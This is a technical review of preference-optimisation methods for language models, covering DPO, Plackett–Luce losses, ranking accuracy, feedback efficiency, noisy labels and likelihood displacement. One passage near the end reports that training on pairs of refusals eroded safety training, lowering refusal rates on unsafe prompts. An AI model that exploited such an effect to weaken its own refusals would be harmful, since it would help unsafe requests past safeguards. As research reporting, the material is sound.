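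For longer lists, one can average accuracy over pairs or require the exact order. In the example, the scores give the order B, A, C, D, which gets five of the six pairs right but fails an exact-match test. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is 0.67 here. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy for a range of publicly available models. Most of the preference-trained models were below 60% on common datasets. (For UltraFeedback, they required the exact order of four responses, which a random guess gets right only 4% of the time, so a low figure there is less surprising.) Four models had these results on the AlpacaFarm validation data:

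| Model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy per token | Median ideal accuracy | Median ideal accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% | 97% |

The per-token figures divide each log-probability by the response's length. Without this correction, the results fall below chance, partly because raters often prefer longer answers and every extra token lowers a response's probability. However, Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. A model's actual outputs are sampled from the uncorrected probabilities.

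### Why DPO leaves wrong rankings in place

The ideal figures come from working out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefer w to l, the optimal policy satisfies

π*(w)/π*(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) · (α/(1−α))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 and 70% of raters agreeing, the last factor is about 4,800, so perfect training would correct the order even if the reference model made the worse response 1,000 times as probable. With 55% agreement, the factor is only about 7, and the order would stay wrong. Some errors therefore occur by design, because training keeps the model close to the reference model. But the ideal accuracies are mostly above 90%, so these errors account for only a small part of the shortfall.

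The rest comes from how DPO trains. To correct a pair, the winner's lead in score must exceed β times the log of the reference model's preference for the loser. With β = 0.1, a preference of 1,000 to 1 means the lead has to reach 0.69, where the DPO loss on that pair is 0.41. If the reference model favours the loser by e^50 to 1, which is quite possible when one answer is much longer, the lead has to reach 5, where the loss is 0.007 and the gradient is tiny. DPO's weight on a pair depends on the lead in score, so it starts at ½ for every pair, whether the reference model ranked it slightly wrong, badly wrong or right.

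In experiments by Chen and colleagues, DPO rarely corrected a wrong ranking, even on the training data, and the reference model's probabilities largely determined which pairs ended up ranked correctly. The average loss can still be low, because it falls when DPO widens the lead on pairs the reference model already ranks correctly.

These experiments tested RLHF and DPO. However, Plackett–Luce, LiPO-λ and PPA also rank responses by the score s, which depends on the reference model, so using more responses per prompt doesn't remove that dependence. Even a perfect NDCG means only that the scores put the responses in the right order.

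Zhao, Wang and Yin later counted how often training corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly by probability. By the time all three losses had levelled off, PPA had corrected such pairs more often than DPO or LiPO-λ. Whether a pair was corrected still depended heavily on the reference model's original preference. PPA's higher rate may partly reflect differences in how far the methods move the policy, and comparing them at equal KL divergence from the reference model would help to isolate that effect.

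### Better rankings and better answers

Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model, but became anti-correlated once the policy had moved too far from it. Zhou and colleagues found strong correlations between the two over the course of training, which fits the first phase.

Ranking accuracy and win rate probably stop improving together because they are measured on different text. Ranking accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, while win rate is measured on what the policy currently writes. Early in training, the two sets of text are similar enough that an improvement on one carries over to the other. After a lot of training, the policy may put most of its probability on answers unlike any in the dataset, and its ranking accuracy is then a poor guide to the quality of its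 output.

Optimising the model's probabilities more directly does not guarantee better answers either. RRHF and SimPO score responses without a reference model, so their training objectives are much closer to ranking accuracy. In Tang and Feng's tests, SimPO had the best length-controlled AlpacaEval result for Llama 3, but its win rate on UltraFeedback was 50.2%, well below DPO's 62.4%. RRHF's win rate there was 44.3%, barely above the starting model's 42.5%.

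PPA is the only case in the three studies with evidence of both better ranking and better answers, and its lead in answer quality is small. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. It is more useful as a diagnostic. For example, before training starts, a developer can use it to find pairs that the reference model ranks so badly that DPO is unlikely to correct them.

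## How much can be learned from a given amount of feedback

Judging how efficiently a method uses feedback requires counting prompts, judgements, generated responses and training compute separately, because methods that use less of one often use more of another.

When people supply the labels, the number of judgements usually limits how much can be learned, but when a reward model supplies them, the compute needed to generate responses and train on them matters more. Choosing the group size in online reinforcement learning involves the same trade-off.

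Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the number of judgements doesn't have to grow with the number of responses sampled in training. It depends instead on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be. They describe an interface that keeps every candidate reward function that is consistent with the answers collected so far. When training needs a reward for a new response, the interface checks whether the candidates give it roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without requesting a judgement. Otherwise it requests several comparisons between the new response and one fixed response, and discards the candidates that the answers rule out. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the formula linking rewards to choices is known.

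### The cost of making a ranking

A ranking of four responses has 24 possible results, so it carries at most log₂ 24 (about 4.6) bits of information. A comparison carries at most 1 bit, so no procedure can always sort four responses in four comparisons. Five comparisons are enough. Three knockout comparisons find the best response and put three of the four in order, and two more place the remaining one.

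Five separate pairs would carry up to 5 bits, so a ranking gives no more information per comparison than pairs do. Much of the saving comes from the annotator having less to read. Ranking four responses requires reading five texts (one prompt and four responses), while judging five pairs on different prompts requires reading 15 (five prompts and ten responses). If the prompt is a long document and the responses are short summaries, the ranking takes about a fifth of the reading time.

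The separate pairs cover five prompts instead of one, which probably helps the trained model to generalise. But they need ten generated responses instead of four.

The limit of 4.6 bits applies only if all 24 orders are equally likely in advance and the annotator makes no mistakes. If D is obviously the worst response, only six orders remain plausible and the limit drops to 2.6 bits. Longer rankings also take more work per response. Ranking nine responses takes up to 19 comparisons, and an annotator who forgets an earlier response has to read it again. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people for preferences over no more than seven options.

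### Full rankings and split pairs

Once a developer has a ranking, the remaining question is how much a loss can extract from it. Zhu and colleagues analysed this for a reward model of the form r = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ is a fixed list of d features, such as the output of a language model's last hidden layer, and training estimates only the weights θ. They assumed that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and compared two estimators:

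- The full-ranking estimator chooses the weights that make the observed rankings most probable.
- The split estimator fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs in each ranking as if they were independent.

The full-ranking estimator and the split estimator both converge to the true weights as the number of rankings, n, grows. For large n, the full-ranking estimator has lower variance because it uses the correct probability of each ranking. The split estimator multiplies the probabilities of overlapping pairs, which does not give the probability of the ranking.

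The bounds that they proved for finite n seem to favour the split estimator. Leaving out constants, the errors are at most

split pairs: √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

full ranking: K² · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability 1 − δ. The factor K² makes the second bound 16 times larger for lists of four and 81 times larger for lists of nine. Zhu and colleagues say that this probably reflects a loose analysis of the full-ranking estimator. A bound limits how bad an estimator can be, so a larger bound doesn't prove that the estimator is worse.

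Their simulation supports the large-sample result. They drew three-dimensional features and weights at random, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both estimators. Both estimators' errors shrank with more rankings. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine responses than with four.

When all the responses are equally good, the split estimator needs about 6.5% more rankings than the full-ranking estimator to reach the same variance with K = 4, and 14% more with K = 9. It never needs more than a third extra, however long the list. These figures apply only to this case, but they suggest why Plackett–Luce and DPO over all pairs performed so similarly in the side-by-side experiments, since a 6.5% saving in data would be hard to detect in a win rate.

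Later theory has improved on the K² bound. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed under Plackett–Luce if the learner chooses informative items to rank. In the same work, splitting the rankings into pairs was faster and gave better results in practice than fitting Plackett–Luce, so lower variance in theory does not guarantee a better reward model.

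More rankings also can't compensate for poor coverage of some responses. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the learner has. The estimate for a rarely compared response is unreliable and can be the highest by chance. They propose a pessimistic estimate that lowers the reward of poorly covered responses, which makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see the penalty for moving away from the reference model as a practical way to achieve something similar.

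### Naming only the winner

It might seem that picking the best of nine responses should teach a model much more than picking the better of two. For a fixed set of items, theory gives a different answer. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, considered a learner who repeatedly shows an annotator k of n items and wants to rank all n. The ranking may misplace two items only if their Plackett–Luce weights differ by less than ε, and it must meet this standard with probability 1 − δ. If the annotator names only the winner, the number of rounds needed in the worst case is of the order

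(n/ε²) · ln(n/δ)

When the annotator names only the winner from a set of k items, increasing k brings essentially no improvement over pairs. If the annotator ranks the top m items instead, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* reports the same pattern for finding a single near-best item.

Each round produces one winner, so T rounds produce T wins across the n items, regardless of set size. Ranking the top m items instead produces m placings per round.

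Each kind of feedback can also be measured in independently judged pairs. Under Plackett–Luce, if j responses are equally good, one choice between them gives as much statistical information about their rewards as 2 · (1 − 1/j) pairs drawn at random from them. A ranking is a series of such choices, and its value in pairs is the sum of theirs.

| Feedback on one prompt | Responses | Comparisons needed, at most | Limit in bits | Worth in independent pairs |
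|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Top 2 of four | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Best of nine | 9 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 19 | 18.5 | 12.3 |

Naming the best response in a list gives at most as much information as two independent pairs, however long the list is. A ranking of nine responses gives about as much as 12 independent pairs, though it implies 36. No row in the table yields more than one independent pair per comparison, so the factor of m reduces the number of rounds but not the number of comparisons an annotator makes.

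A ranking can also be split into independent comparisons. In the Plackett–Luce model, each response has separate random noise, so the result for A against B is independent of the result for C against D. Pairing off K responses, using each only once, therefore gives K/2 independent comparisons. Theory for independent pairs applies to these directly, but they use only part of the ranking's information. A ranking of four responses gives two pairs this way, although the full ranking is worth 3.8 independent comparisons.

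These results carry over only partly to language models. Saha and Gopalan's learner can query the same items repeatedly and choose each set based on earlier answers. In preference optimisation, annotators usually judge each response once, and the model must generalise to responses nobody has judged. In the worst case, the items are also nearly tied, whereas when one response is clearly the best, naming it reliably settles several comparisons.

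### Best-of-N pairs

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairs, and how this depends on N, the number of responses sampled for each pair.

Their analysis is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh random sample. Let F be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. For y to be the best of N, the other N−1 responses must all be worse, which has probability F^(N−1). The ideal Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of how often a response appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. If responses are numerous and never tie, this comes to

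r(y) = (N − 1) · log F + constant

This reward orders responses correctly for any N, and the gaps between their rewards widen as N grows. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. A wider gap makes learning easier because only a larger estimation error can reverse the order.

When both responses come from the same set, the formula no longer holds exactly. The chosen response then always beats the rejected one, so an unrestricted reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between their rewards. Pukdee and colleagues proved that for reward models with bounded outputs, the learned gaps approach those of the simpler case as N increases.

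The drawback of a large N is that the data contain fewer kinds of comparison. Both responses in a pair can be below the median only if all N samples are. This happens in 25% of sets when N is 2, but in only one of 65,536 when N is 16. With a large N, almost every comparison therefore involves a response near the top, and pairing the best with the worst also leaves out the middle. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of *connectivity*, meaning that the training pairs no longer constrain the reward differences that matter in the test. This loss may also help explain why the DPO models trained by Xiao and colleagues stopped improving as the number of samples per prompt grew.

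The best N therefore depends on the number of pairs. With few pairs, estimation errors are large, so wide gaps help. As the number of pairs grows, the errors shrink and coverage matters more. In a synthetic test, larger values of N did better on small datasets, but with 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any of them. With 131,072 pairs, it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

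Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on responses that Llama 3.1 8B had generated for UltraFeedback prompts. A Skywork reward model supplied the labels, and the underlying language model was kept frozen. With best-versus-random pairs, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. On large datasets, small values of N caught up with larger ones but didn't overtake them. They suggest that accuracy on the real test set may have depended less on coverage than accuracy on the synthetic one. They averaged the results over three runs.

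The paper recommends a large N, the number of responses to choose from, when labels are scarce. But this advice counts each finished pair as one label, and finding the best of 16 responses takes much more work than choosing between two. The paper says a knockout tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, or four when N is 16. However, log₂ N is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15.

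| | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons to find the best | 30,720 | 8,192 |
| Responses processed in one pass of training | 4,096 | 16,384 |

By this count, N = 16 needs twice the generation and almost four times the comparisons, but less training and, if each prompt supplies one pair, fewer prompts. With human judges, it is worthwhile only if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as choosing between two. That may be true of images, which people can take in at a glance, but it is unlikely for long written answers.

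The quality of the sampled responses matters as well as their number. Because F measures a response's rank among the samples, the learned gap between two responses widens when more of the samples fall between them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 by oversampling parts of the quality range. On a safety dataset, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, oversampling low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while oversampling high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. Oversampling high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems, because the test compared correct solutions with plausible wrong ones.

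When human labels are noisy, very easy pairs are also worth avoiding because they carry little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that under Bradley–Terry the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better response wins. For the same difference in features, a pair with p = 0.99 carries about 4% as much information as an even one. Pukdee and colleagues assume that labels are always correct, so this effect doesn't appear in their analysis. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that use such calculations to choose which comparisons to request next, and from which annotators.

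### Data savings and training time

Tang and Feng report that a Llama 3 model trained on top-2 lists with the Mallows-RMJ loss needed about 40% of the data to match the AlpacaEval results of DPO trained on the full dataset. The saving may be smaller than it appears, because they don't give a matching curve for DPO, which may also have come close to its final result early on. Part of the saving also probably comes from the loss rather than the lists, since Mallows-RMJ beat DPO on raw AlpacaEval even when both used the same pairs.

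If developers generate five responses per prompt anyway, top-2 feedback would require about as much judging as a best-versus-worst pair. Finding the best and second best of five responses takes up to six comparisons, and so does finding the best and worst. In these experiments, a reward model scored all five responses, so the amount of judging was identical.

Training times differed much more:

| Data from each list of five | Responses processed per prompt | Training time (hours) | Hours per response |
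|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst pair, DPO | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Top-2 list | 5 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| All seven pairs from the top-2 list, DPO | 14 | 11.5 | 0.82 |

Training time was roughly proportional to the number of responses processed, regardless of the loss. Plackett–Luce and Mallows-RMJ took equally long on the same lists, and ranking more of the responses in a list of a given size made little difference. Grouping the pairs by prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, should make the all-pairs run take about as long as the top-2 run.

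Training on top-2 lists for 40% of the data would take about 1.4 hours, almost the same as DPO on all the data. The method would then need fewer prompts, generated responses and judgements, but would save hardly any training time.

### Rankings and pairs in a robot study

Katkuri and colleagues compared rankings and pairs using the same number of queries for each, but they trained a simulated robot arm instead of a language model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, judged which camera frames showed the most progress on a task. Those judgements were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the robot's policy. In each of 182 feedback rounds, GPT-5.6 Luna answered four queries, each about a pair of images or a set of three, four or five. Katkuri and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings either with the Plackett–Luce loss or after splitting them into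 pairs.

The table gives average success rates (%) over five runs.

| Images per query and loss | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, pairwise | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| 3, Plackett–Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| 4, Plackett–Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| 5, Plackett–Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |

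The standard errors range from about 3 to 22 points. After correction for multiple tests, none of the differences between Plackett–Luce and split pairs was statistically significant. The largest, 26% against 7% on the button task, had a corrected p-value of 0.405. Five runs per method may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

Rankings also showed no consistent advantage over single pairs, even though a ranking of five is worth about 5.4 independent pairs by the calculation above. The images came at random from stored attempts, so some lists probably contained nearly identical frames that the labelling model couldn't order reliably.

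In one version of the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues used one ranking of three images per round, which needed 182 calls to the labelling model. Single pairs needed 728 calls, and a pairwise method that makes two calls per pair needed 1,456. Average success was 49% with rankings, compared with 89% and 92% for the two pairwise methods. The five runs with rankings ranged from 0% to 85%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that one ranking can replace several pairs. A ranking of three provides about as much information as 2.3 pairs, so the rankings provided less information per round than four pairs would have.

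### Telling annotator types apart

Developers can't learn some facts about annotators from comparisons, no matter how many they collect. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) calls a model *identifiable* if the exact choice probabilities would be enough to determine its parameters. If a model isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind can't determine them either.

Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent and chose at random. If each comparison comes from a different anonymous annotator, pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two situations, however many are collected. Asking each annotator for the best of the three can distinguish them, because the two camps choose A half the time, C half the time and B never,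 while indifferent annotators choose each response a third of the time.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) with work on this contrast between two-way and three-way feedback. The subtitle of their paper refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". The example shows that three-way choices can identify annotator types when pairs can't, but whether either kind of feedback can identify them depends on the conditions.

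Pairwise comparisons fail here partly because there are so few responses. For K responses, a model with two types of annotator, each following Bradley–Terry, has 2(K−1) + 1 unknown parameters, which are K−1 relative rewards for each type and the share of annotators who belong to the first type. Four responses give seven unknowns but only six pairwise probabilities. Five give nine unknowns and ten probabilities, so this counting argument no longer rules out identification.

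Several comparisons from the same annotator also help. In the two-camp example, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas indifferent annotators show no such pattern. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) describes an algorithm that uses several comparisons from each annotator to recover the annotator types.

Three-way choices can also fail to distinguish two populations, as the same paper shows with an example of four responses. In one population, half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. For any three of the responses, both populations give the same rankings with the same frequencies. Asking annotators for their top two of all four wouldn't distinguish the populations either, but asking for a full ranking would. Real annotators are less consistent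 than this, but populations close to the example would still take a lot of data to tell apart.

Pairwise comparisons can sometimes show that a single Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, but not why. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry annotators don't follow any single Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose one type of annotator prefers A to B 90% of the time and is indifferent between B and C, while the other type is indifferent between A and B and prefers B to C 90% of the time. Both types then prefer A to C 90% of the time. An equal mixture of the two prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two figures would predict about 84% for the third.

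The form of feedback also affects what a single reward model learns from the same divided group of annotators. In the two-camp example, pairwise comparisons give B, the compromise answer, the same reward as A and C. Best-of-three choices drive B's reward down without limit because nobody picks it. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the full rankings puts B's reward slightly above the others, by 0.35, because nobody ranks it last.

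A developer can recover the average of the types' rewards from pairs, but doing so discards much of the data. Suppose one annotator of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous results. The odds among those results depend on the sum of the types' reward differences, and therefore on the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three types, any loss that reliably recovers the best policy must ignore the pairs on which annotators disagree. In the mixture above, ignoring those pairs would discard half the judgements on A and B.

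Besides using longer lists, developers can ask annotators the same question again and let them abstain. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers both options. Repeated questions distinguish people with a settled preference from people who are guessing, and abstentions reveal near-ties that a forced choice hides. Both are easier to arrange than a long ranking. Repeated questions help only if the dataset records which judgements came from the same person, so each judgement needs an anonymous annotator identifier.

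## Stability under noisy labels, near-ties and falling likelihoods

Researchers use "stable" in three senses. A stable method may tolerate wrong labels, produce gradients of moderate and steady size, or avoid making good responses less probable than they were before training. A method can have one of these properties without the others. In some experiments, models ranked unseen responses almost perfectly but could no longer write a sentence.

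### How far a wrong label spreads

Wrongly ranking D first in the four-response example reverses three pairs. With this ranking, a Plackett–Luce loss trains the model to choose D from all four responses, then A from A, B and C, then B from B and C. Only the first choice is false, but the error also weakens the later two, which can't lower D's score because D is no longer in the list.

| Ranking used | Pairs reversed | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
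|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (correct) | 0 of 6 | +0.72 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.62 |
| A, C, B, D (near-tie swapped) | 1 of 6 | +0.72 | −0.90 | +0.60 | −0.42 |
| D, A, B, C (wrong top rank) | 3 of 6 | +0.42 | −0.69 | −0.62 | +0.90 |

Suppose the correct ranking of four responses is A, B, C, D, with B and C similar in quality. If the labels swap B and C, the error mostly affects those two responses, and the loss still raises A and lowers D. If the labels put D first, the loss raises the worst response most strongly.

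### Training against the worst ranking

Wu and colleagues modified the Plackett–Luce loss to allow for such mistakes. Their loss treats the given ranking as correct with a weight of 1 − ρ and gives the remaining weight to whichever ranking would make the loss largest:

loss = (1 − ρ) · L(given ranking) + ρ · L(worst ranking)

Here L is the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, and the *radius* ρ sets how much error to allow for. Wu and colleagues proved that sorting the responses from the lowest current score to the highest gives the worst ranking, in which each position goes to the least probable response remaining. This avoids searching through all the possible orders, which number 362,880 for nine responses.

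In the example, the worst ranking is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 4.94, compared with 2.23 for the correct ranking. When ρ is 0.05, the combined loss is 2.36, and the pushes on A, B, C and D become +0.69, −0.16, +0.01 and −0.54.

Suppose there are only two responses. If the model's current ranking contradicts the label, the worst ranking is the labelled one, so the correction is zero and the label has its full effect. If the model's ranking matches the label, the correction pulls the two scores back together, and the loss is lowest when the winner's score leads by log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 for a radius ρ of 0.05. The robust loss therefore limits how far any label, right or wrong, can push the scores apart, but it doesn't identify or discount suspicious labels.

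### Tests with corrupted rankings

Wu and colleagues tested the loss by corrupting some of the training rankings in UltraFeedback lists of four responses. Near-tie corruption swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest annotated scores, and top-rank corruption moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They measured Kendall's tau between the trained model's ranking and the clean ranking on held-out lists.

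| Model and training labels | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| Near-tie swapped in every list | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| Top rank wrong in 40% of lists | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Top rank wrong in every list | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
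| Near-tie swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top rank wrong in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top rank wrong in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Swapped near-ties do much less harm than wrong winners. The 8B Plackett–Luce model's tau fell from 0.362 to 0.322 when every training list had a swapped near-tie, and to 0.103 when every list had a wrong winner.

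These results have no error bars. For the 0.6B model with clean labels and a radius of 0.10, Wu and colleagues report 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another, so differences of about 0.02 mean little. By that standard, the 8B model probably learned more from lists than from pairs when the labels were clean, but the 0.6B model did not.

The advantage of lists when every top rank is wrong supports using more of each list, but not necessarily a listwise loss. DPO trained on one chosen and one rejected response per list. If the chosen response was the top-ranked one, the corruption spoiled DPO's only comparison, while two of the three Plackett–Luce choices stayed true. DPO over all pairs would also have kept some true comparisons.

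With a radius of 0.05, the robust loss improved on ordinary Plackett–Luce by about 0.04 in the most extreme condition. The gain disappeared at a radius of 0.10, so it either depends on careful tuning or is partly luck. At a more plausible error rate of 40%, the robust loss led by only 0.008 on both models. Larger radii were clearly harmful. On the 0.6B model, with near-ties swapped in 40% of lists, tau fell from 0.274 at a radius of 0.05 to 0.103 at 0.5. A small radius otherwise seems to do little harm. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, the robust models trained on clean labels did about as well as ordinary Plackett–Luce or slightly better.

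Results on the older Qwen2.5 models were similar but more scattered. With the top rank wrong in 40% of lists, the 7B model reached a tau of 0.138 with DPO, 0.341 with Plackett–Luce and 0.356 with the robust loss. But the same model trained with DPO did better with 40% of near-ties swapped (0.365) than with clean labels (0.333), a difference that can only be noise between runs.

Two robust versions of DPO did worse than plain DPO when every top rank was wrong, with taus of −0.056 and −0.016 on the 8B model. Both versions give extra weight to high-loss examples, which helps if those examples are hard but correctly labelled, and hurts if their loss is high because the label is wrong.

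### More candidates from a noisy reward model

Wu and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which the policy generated two or four candidates per prompt and a reward model ranked them. The table shows the trained model's win rates against the starting model's responses, judged by the reward model, and against the dataset's chosen responses, judged by GPT-4. The robust rows use a radius of 0.02 for the 0.6B model and 0.05 for the 8B model, the best of the values tried.

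| Candidates and loss | 0.6B, reward model | 0.6B, GPT-4 | 8B, reward model | 8B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, ordinary | 61.7% | 7.8% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| 2, robust | 62.9% | 10.2% | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| 4, ordinary | 61.7% | 5.9% | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 4, robust | 64.1% | 10.5% | 71.9% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, going from two candidates to four did not reliably improve results. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger lists require the reward model to make finer distinctions, so its rankings contain more errors. The correction helped both pairs and lists, and with it the two extra candidates added between 0.3 and 2.4 points. The reward-model percentages are all consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, which would give each a margin of error of about six points, so the whole pattern could be due to chance.

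A simpler way to handle near-ties is to leave them unranked. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a method for recommender systems, trains on a set of preferred items and a set of dispreferred ones, with no reliable order within either set. The exact Plackett–Luce probability of such a split is a sum over every compatible ranking, which quickly becomes intractable, so the method uses an approximation. The approach would suit code generation, where several programs may be correct. Top-k feedback likewise leaves the responses below the top k unranked.

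### Why preferred responses become less probable

DPO can make preferred responses less probable even when the labels are correct. Suppose that at the start of DPO training the preferred response has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110, and that training moves them to −105 and −130. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the preferred response is now about 150 times less probable.

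Some falls in likelihood are intended. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small DPO step raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies, and lowers it otherwise. In the four-response example, B falls because it wins two of its three comparisons, while the current scores imply 2.17 wins. The difference, −0.17, equals B's push under the all-pairs loss.

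In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for any drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must gain the probability that the preferred ones lose. This is harmless if those responses are equally good, but they can also be much worse.

Models were trained on a single prompt with one-word answers to rule out complicated causes of falling likelihoods. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the answers that gained.

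The explanation lies in how a language model picks its next token. It summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state and scores each token by the inner product of that state with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's. Suppose, for illustration, that the vectors have two components and the first represents negation:

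| Token | Vector | Change in score after a step in the direction "No" − "Never" = (−0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1.0, 0.3) | −0.11 |
| Never | (1.2, 0.0) | −0.24 |
| Yes | (−1.0, 0.3) | +0.29 |

The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 0.13, as intended. But subtracting one negative word's vector from the other's removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction happens to align best with "Yes".

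For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the CHES score, which is higher when the model's hidden states for the two responses in a pair are more similar. They trained models with DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at different levels of this score. The higher a group's score, the more the preferred responses' probability fell, though it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links displacement to similar pairs, and reports that it affects held-out responses as well as the training data.

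The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt in a set and trained the model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another shifted probability towards compliance, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

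### Whether lists help

A longer list doesn't fix the underlying problem, because DPO over all pairs, Plackett–Luce and LiPO-λ don't constrain the overall level of the scores. Lists are also likely to make the problem worse, because several samples from one model usually include similar texts, and a loss on the full ranking has to separate all of them. Using only the best and worst responses tends to give a pair that differs, unless every sample is a refusal.

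The other reason is that a full ranking needs a wider spread of scores. Once the winner of a pair leads by 5, the gradient of a logistic loss is about 1% of its starting value, so further training barely widens the gap. A ranking of four responses needs about that lead between each of its three adjacent pairs, which puts the best and worst about 15 apart. Since a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, much of the extra distance will probably come from lowering the log-probabilities of the lower-ranked responses.

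The most direct evidence comes from *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026), which trained models with a Plackett–Luce loss on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving decisions. After 504 steps, Llama-2-7B picked the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost all of its own output was a single meaningless token, repeated. The best responses' average log-probability per token had dropped by 11, and the others had fallen further the more often they were the loser in a choice. Fourteen of the 17 base models collapsed in a similar way, though some took up to six times as much training to do so.

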